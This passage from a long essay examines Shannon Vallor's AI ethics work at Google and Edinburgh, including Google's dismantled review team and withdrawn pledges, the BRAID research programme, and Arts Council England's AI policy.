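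The later paper, *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), is still the most candid account of ethics training inside Google. It draws on notes, interviews and planning documents from over 70 workshops, which about 1,000 people attended between 2019 and 2025. The researchers wanted to know why engineers took some sessions seriously and dismissed others, and they identified 24 ways in which a workshop can fail. In one session, a senior manager spoke first and presented the project's ethics as a justification for decisions he had already made, while junior staff kept quiet. The facilitators asked for written answers before any discussion and invited junior engineers by name to speak, and by the afternoon those engineers were challenging the manager.

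Two of their findings bear on Vallor's approach. The first is that facilitators learned to avoid philosophical terms, including the word "virtue", because they put engineers off. But one of the workshop's stated goals is moral courage, which it describes as acting like someone "naturally inclined" to do what is morally informed. That is a fair definition of a virtue, so engineers may accept some of the philosophy more readily when it isn't named. The second finding supports Vallor's view that good intentions need procedures. Teams that wrote their objectives into planning documents showed signs of returning to them later, while workshops that ended in general discussion "typically left little trace".

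This is weak evidence, as Lange and colleagues acknowledge. Teams volunteered, most of the researchers worked for Google, and nobody compared these teams with similar ones that had no workshop. In 2023 they said they were researching whether the method works, but three years later they still had no formal evaluation of outcomes. They also accept that no workshop can resolve a conflict between commercial pressure and social values.

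### The team breaks up and the pledges go

In January 2024 Google broke up the Responsible Innovation team. The team had carried out over 500 reviews the year before, including one of the chatbot Bard, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, which summarises a WIRED investigation. The team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, suddenly left her post. The team had about 30 members, and BTW Media reported that 90% of them moved to trust and safety, the department that fights abuse of Google's services. The lead specialist on the ethics of the AI Principles left for Salesforce. A Google spokesman said the reorganisation would strengthen and extend responsible innovation across the company, but would not explain how reviews would work afterwards.

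A year later, on 4 February 2025, Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, defended the new principles in a blog post. They pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together on AI that "supports national security". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, called the new commitments imprecise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) and urged Google to honour the old ones and put preventing harm before profit.

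Hassabis and Manyika have a serious argument for rewriting the weapons pledge, since a democracy needs defending and somebody has to build the equipment. But it is a much weaker argument for also dropping Google's promise to avoid surveillance that violates international norms.

In 2018, staff protests helped end Google's part in one Pentagon project. In June 2026, a Google director resigned over the company's new AI contracts with the Pentagon (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*).

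Google decided to move its safety reviewers again that summer. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a 90-person AI responsibility team would go from DeepMind to global affairs, and critics feared that its members would lose independence and access to the information they need. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, on a Russian technology site, that the team assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The Responsible Innovation team was also in global affairs before its break-up.

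Google still has formal safety checks. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that in September 2026 the company raised its security level for three types of dangerous capability and began tracking models at stages below its red lines for misalignment and weapons of mass destruction. These checks concern what a model can do, while the reviews Vallor worked on also covered who would use a product and for what. For example, Celebrity Recognition could have helped someone follow a stranger, even though it would never have come near a red line for nuclear weapons.

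In July 2024, six months after the team's break-up, Vallor was asked what should come next for AI ethics. Speaking about the industry in general, she told Hendrix (2024), in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, that organisations' commitment to responsible AI "has waxed and waned", along with the resources they give it. She wanted AI to mature as medicine had, into a profession whose members regard ethical review as part of doing the job well, and she thought regulation or public resistance might have to force the change.

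### Was it ethics washing?

A sceptic could describe the whole episode as ethics washing. Google wrote its principles under pressure from its own staff, hired a respected philosopher, and published encouraging figures about courses and reviews. It then dispersed the reviewers and withdrew the promises that had done most to calm the protest. On this reading, Google gained several years of goodwill from the ethics programme while giving up very little.

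But some of the reviews changed what Google did, and a programme that existed only for show would have had little reason to refuse paying customers. Google held back a general facial recognition service, restricted Celebrity Recognition, and kept its text-to-speech models closed. Andrew Moore, who ran AI at Google Cloud, told Kahn (2022), in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*, that the company had also turned down a customer who wanted software to judge how stressed callers were from their voices and breathing. Google thought the risk of racial or ethnic bias was too great.

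These examples come from Google's own reports and one of its executives, and companies tend to publicise their better decisions. Google might also have made some of these decisions anyway, because a facial recognition scandal would have been bad for business. Even so, the evidence suggests that the programme improved particular products but had no power over strategy. Reviewers could narrow a product or recommend against it, but executives could rewrite their principles or dissolve their team, as one would expect from Crawford's objection about power.

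The two readings are also less opposed than they sound. A careful review of Celebrity Recognition can both protect people from surveillance and make the company look good. The good publicity becomes a problem when outsiders take it to mean that the company has made a binding commitment, and the events of 2025 showed that it had not.

### The paper on AI assistants

Vallor kept working with Google researchers after she left. In April 2024, three months after the team's break-up, Google DeepMind published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length paper with 57 authors from Google, universities and a think tank. It examines AI agents that can plan and carry out long tasks for a user. The following month Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described such assistants as core to the company's vision.

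Vallor co-wrote the chapter on which relationships between people and assistants are acceptable with Keeling, one of the Moral Imagination researchers, and others (Manzini, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024). The chapter, *Appropriate Relationships*, draws on virtue ethics, bioethics, care ethics and robot ethics, and assesses relationships by four values: benefit, human flourishing, autonomy and care.

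The distinction between benefit and flourishing owes most to Vallor's earlier concerns. She gave Hendrix the example of an AI companion that brings a lonely person pleasure and relieves their anxiety, but gradually cuts them off from other people. The user benefits every day but becomes less able to live well. If the company then switches the companion off, the user may no longer know how to find support elsewhere. This is an example of the moral deskilling Vallor described in 2016.

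Hendrix brought up a user of Replika, a companion app, who liked having a partner without baggage, ego or family. Vallor replied that difficulty in relationships is partly how people grow. She compared this difficulty to physical pain, since people born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly. A designer could add a setting that makes the companion more argumentative, but she doubted that this would preserve what matters, because people would often never choose the friction they need.

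The paper recommends that developers accept duties of care towards users and society, but it cannot oblige Google to build its assistants that way. At the end of the interview, Gabriel, a DeepMind researcher, said he hoped the paper would start a wider conversation about which technologies people want. Vallor answered that conversation was not enough. She warned against "giving people a voice, but not a say" and said that decision-making power had to be shared as well.

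## The Edinburgh centre and the BRAID programme

Vallor moved to the University of Edinburgh in February 2020, and that August the university launched the Centre for Technomoral Futures with her as its director. This gave her an ethics programme to run, whereas at Google she had advised on one that other people controlled. The centre is part of the Edinburgh Futures Institute, which brings together researchers from across the university. A ten-year gift from the investment firm Baillie Gifford supports the centre. Vallor's chair, the first doctoral scholarships and the centre manager's post all carry the firm's name, so at least in its early years the centre depended heavily on one donor.

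The university already had plans for a research hub on data and AI ethics when Vallor put herself forward to lead it, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Towards a technomoral future*. The university would probably have opened a similar centre without her book, but it probably wouldn't have called it "technomoral".

### Teaching technical and moral knowledge together

The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *EFI launches Centre for Technomoral Futures* argued that people need to combine technical and moral knowledge to design and govern complex social systems well, and that universities usually develop the two separately. Suppose a bank wants software to decide who gets a loan. A computer scientist can make it equally accurate for men and women without asking whether this is the kind of fairness that matters, and a philosopher can define fairness without knowing whether any software could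 achieve it.

The centre mainly responds by training people who can do both. Its first five doctoral students started in September 2020, with supervisors in six of the university's schools and projects on AI and data in agriculture, medicine, social robotics, education and finance. Savina Kim, a researcher at the centre based in the School of Informatics, studied algorithmic fairness in financial services and wrote a white paper on it for Smart Data Foundry, which works with financial data. Another researcher, Joe Noteboom, advised the university on how it governs data about its students. Vallor mentors the whole group, and in 2022 she said its members had the most potential for long-term impact.

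The centre's doctoral training is the part of its work closest to moral self-cultivation. Students spend years working alongside people from other disciplines, which gives habits far more time to form than a workshop does. But the centre reports what its students have published and whom they have advised, neither of which measures character.

In 2021–22, 40 first-year undergraduates took the centre's new course on the ethics and politics of data. A master's degree in data and AI ethics followed in 2023, drawing on philosophy, law, informatics and the social study of science. Vallor developed the degree with five colleagues and directed it. The university also approved a compulsory course, Ethical Data Futures, for every master's student in the Futures Institute, including those who had not chosen to study ethics.

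In November 2021, the centre and other groups organised a conference during the COP26 climate talks, and over 600 people from more than 25 countries registered. The next month, the centre launched a series of public events, Technomoral Conversations, with a discussion of large language models, a year before ChatGPT came out. More than 200 people registered to hear Iason Gabriel of DeepMind, who later worked with Vallor on the AI assistants paper.

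The Centre for Technomoral Futures also reported more than £4 million in competitive research grants for 2020 to 2022. Most of that must have been BRAID's first award of £3.5 million, which Vallor won with Ewa Luger, a professor at Edinburgh College of Art.

By 2026 Vallor was leading the centre with Emily Sullivan, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Centre for Technomoral Futures*. The centre had a postdoctoral researcher and a small administrative team, and the master's degree was still running.

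### Advising governments

Vallor took on public roles almost as soon as she reached Scotland. From March 2020 she chaired the Scottish Government's Data Delivery Group, which reviews progress on the government's data plans. She joined Scotland's expert group on digital ethics and the advisory boards of Research Data Scotland and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. She also advised QCovid, a Scottish pandemic project, on ethics. At the UK level, she served on the National Statistician's committee on inclusive data. In June 2022 she gave evidence to the Scottish Parliament about who should be accountable for AI in the public sector.

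These appointments show that governments wanted Vallor's advice, but the centre's report does not identify any decision that changed because of it. Her framework is visible in one case, in April 2020, when she told a cross-party group at Westminster that public trust in AI for fighting COVID-19 depended on transparency, humility and honest discussion of risks. Humility and honesty are both technomoral virtues, and she was asking institutions to show them. However, a good public health official might have given the same advice without drawing on virtue ethics.

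### BRAID's money and leadership

BRAID, short for Bridging Responsible AI Divides, originated in a 2022 call for bids, "Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem", from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public body that funds university research. Luger and Vallor won with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how data and AI affect society, as their partner. Vallor sits on the institute's Oversight Board, according to her university profile. The other main partner is the BBC's research and development department.

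The first award was £3.5 million over three years, according to Edinburgh Innovations' *Ensuring Responsible Governance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. BRAID has since grown to £15.9 million over six years. Official pages give different end dates. UK Research and Innovation, the council's parent body, gives May 2029 in *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*, while the Institute for Design Informatics gives 30 November 2028 on its page of the same title.

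Luger co-directs that institute and holds a chair in human-data interaction, the study of how people deal with data and the systems that use it. BRAID looks at least as much like her field as like Vallor's. It sends researchers into organisations to work on problems with the people who have them, as designers often do and philosophers seldom do. The research council also shaped BRAID through its rules for the largest projects, which required teams from several disciplines, with most of the core members from the arts and humanities, and excluded work that was mainly theoretical.

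| Type of project | Number and funding | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping projects | 10, sharing £2.2 million | Six months from February 2024 |
| First group of fellowships | 17, sharing £2.4 million | 12 or 18 months each |
| Demonstrators | 3, costing up to £1.1 million each | Three years from early 2025 |
| UK–US collaborations | 7, funded in 2025 | Up to two years |

The scoping projects worked out what responsible AI would mean in sectors such as education, policing and the creative industries. One of them, FRAIM at the University of Sheffield, had a team that included a computer scientist, sociologists, a philosopher and a member of the library staff.

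Outside organisations could set a problem for a fellowship, or researchers could bring their own partner. Edinburgh Innovations lists some of the problems. Microsoft Research asked how AI could give people joyful and empowering experiences, and the Scottish Parliament asked how to help its members respond to AI. Inter-Ikea asked how a company's culture and values affect the way it introduces AI, which is the question closest to Vallor's own interests. In *New £2.4M Initiative Pairs Researchers, Firms for Responsible AI Use*, Carter quotes Luger as saying that the fellowships offered "deeper relationships and joint impact".

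UKRI counted 25 fellowships by October 2026. Seven more specialised awards came in 2025 through a partnership with the British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences. These awards support policy and regulatory work in government departments and agencies, according to the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships*.

Each of the three demonstrators tests a way of making AI more responsible in a real setting, with at least two partners from outside universities. They deal with live music, artworks and their archives, and AI's environmental effects. In the second, dancers with disabilities are working with researchers on virtual reality and motion capture, because such systems are often designed for a standard body. Goldsmiths' *Computing researchers partners on responsible AI demonstrator projects* describes the plans. The demonstrators run until about the start of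 2028, so it is too early to judge them.

In September 2026, BRAID opened calls for more fellows, for about seven artworks to show in Edinburgh in August 2027, and for AI that would make the city's festivals more accessible to deaf audiences. The festival accessibility call is worth up to £220,000, according to BRAID's *Open Opportunities*.

### An AI policy for Arts Council England

One of the BRAID fellowships with the clearest results was at Arts Council England, which distributes public and lottery money to the arts. Oonagh Murphy, a lecturer in digital culture at Goldsmiths, University of London, was a fellow there from May 2024 to October 2025. When the fellowship began, Arts Council England had no position on whether its staff could use AI.

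She and the Arts Council's technology team began with a survey, which 254 of about 700 staff answered. Murphy's *Responsible AI in Practice* reports that 42% of respondents already used AI at work, but only 20% had received any training. Artists and arts organisations were also sending staff questions about AI, and just 2% felt very confident answering them.

The team then set up two groups. In one, nine directors met quarterly to examine proposals before they went to the Executive Board. The other included staff of every grade, with views ranging from enthusiastic to openly critical. Some critics were reluctant to join, and the team spent time persuading them that their objections would be useful.

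The team wrote the first draft as guidance, and staff in the second group made 47 comments on it. The directors wanted something stricter because of the legal and reputational risks, so the guidance became a policy. Union representatives asked for the section on environmental responsibility to come first, and the team moved it. The Executive Board adopted the policy in February 2025. Staff also received a list of AI tools marked green, amber or red, and only Microsoft Copilot was green in the first version.

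Staff felt most strongly about grants. They thought that judging applications took expertise and human understanding, and that generative AI should have no part in it for now. The Arts Council made this position public and told applicants they could use AI to help draft their bids.

UKRI's *Building a responsible AI framework for the cultural sector* presents this as confirmation that AI "will not influence decisions" on £600 million of grants a year. The Arts Council's commitment is weaker. It said it does not currently use generative AI to assess applications, make decisions or notify applicants, and that it would announce any change. It had also run a pilot in which AI flagged possibly ineligible applications for a person to check. This was one of five pilots, all kept separate from live work. The Arts Council went on to explore two others, for writing recruitment questions and producing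 case studies.

Still, this is better evidence than the attendance figures from Google, because an organisation changed its rules and told the public about the most important one. The organisation has also created a permanent job helping the arts sector with AI. UKRI says that other institutions, including the National Gallery and the British Council, have begun to engage with or apply Murphy's approach, which she turned into a toolkit of seven guides for them.

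In a follow-up study, Murphy examined 194 projects involving AI that the Arts Council funded between 2019 and 2025. The Arts Council cited the study when recognising digital arts as a new art form, according to Goldsmiths' *Report reveals creative engagement with AI*.

These accounts all come from Murphy, her university, the Arts Council or her funder. None shows whether staff follow the policy, or whether the Arts Council would have written a similar one without her. Murphy designed the staff survey so that the Arts Council could repeat it, and a second round would at least show whether training and confidence had improved.

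BRAID as a whole also appears to have no published independent evaluation. The most recent claim of influence is on the Futures Institute's website, where *BRAID research project shapes new AI strategy* (Macapagal, 2026) reports that BRAID-funded research influenced a new AI strategy at Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster.

### In what sense are they technomoral?

The centre has a stronger claim than BRAID to the word "technomoral". Its founding argument is that nobody can study technology or character properly without studying both, which follows from the claim in *Technology and the Virtues* that technology shapes character. At the launch, its founders said they wanted technologists, policymakers and citizens to become "co-producers of technomoral wisdom". In Vallor's book, technomoral wisdom is one of twelve virtues, and a person acquires it through practice. The founders instead described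 it as something groups of people produce together, more like a body of knowledge.

Virtue became much less visible in the centre's work after its launch. The word "virtue" does not appear in the centre's report on its first two years, and most of the student projects described there and in the university's 2022 profile could have been done in any good AI ethics department. Vallor's own funded research from 2022 was about responsibility. She led a £673,000 project on how people can get proper answers when an autonomous system in health care, finance or government does something unexpected or unwanted.

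BRAID adopts human flourishing, the goal of virtue ethics, but mostly leaves out the virtues. One of its four themes is "humane innovation", which it connects to people's personal, cultural and political flourishing. It also aims to encourage public discussion of a positive vision for AI, "not just harm reduction". This aim closely matches Vallor's complaint that AI principles include too little about what technology should be for, and it is probably her clearest influence on the programme. BRAID's recent call for artists, *Creative Commissions*, treats responsible AI as a matter of relationships and obligations instead of a checklist or a set of rules. Vallor would agree with this view, but so would many people who work on care ethics or design.

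Murphy's fellowship and the demonstrator with dancers both bring the humanities into decisions about AI, which is BRAID's purpose, but neither applies technomoral virtue ethics. Their vocabulary could easily be mistaken for a sign of its influence. The Arts Council based its policy on its corporate values, which include "we care", and on the Nolan Principles, Britain's standards for people in public office. Those principles include selflessness, integrity, honesty and leadership, and so resemble a list of virtues, but they date from 1995, two decades before Vallor's book. Murphy's report mentions neither Vallor nor virtue ethics. In the demonstrator, "methodologies of care" means technical and emotional support for the performers.

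The most interesting use of Vallor's philosophy is in BRAID's history of responsible AI, *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (2025), which she wrote with Fabio Tollon, a researcher at the centre. Tollon and Vallor start from the idea that calling a person responsible suggests that the person has good traits, has behaved well in the past and will do so again. They then argue that companies and states can be responsible in this sense too. In 2018 Vallor had been unsure whether an organisation could have a character, so this argument is a step towards answering the objection that virtue ethics is only for individuals.

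Tollon and Vallor go further and make the flourishing of the whole "ecosystem" of companies, governments, researchers and communities the goal of responsible AI. Vallor had used a similar image in 2022, when she said that a garden isn't flourishing if only one plant is healthy. They also draw on Kate Crawford, who objected that people should talk about power instead of ethics, and build on her work with the artist Vladan Joler tracing the labour, minerals and political power behind AI systems.

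A drawback of the ecosystem idea is that it relies much less on the theory of habit and practice that made the 2016 book distinctive. An engineer can practise honesty, and perhaps a company can, but it is hard to see what it would mean for an ecosystem to practise anything. Tollon and Vallor can still say what a healthy system would look like.

They also say that companies and governments have abandoned earlier commitments, and name Google DeepMind among those that disbanded responsible AI teams. They argue that since 2022 the race to sell generative AI has weakened the commercial reasons for developing it responsibly. BRAID can do little about this directly, because companies can decline to host a fellow. It works with organisations that choose to take part, such as Arts Council England, which wanted a policy and gave Murphy access to its staff, directors and board.
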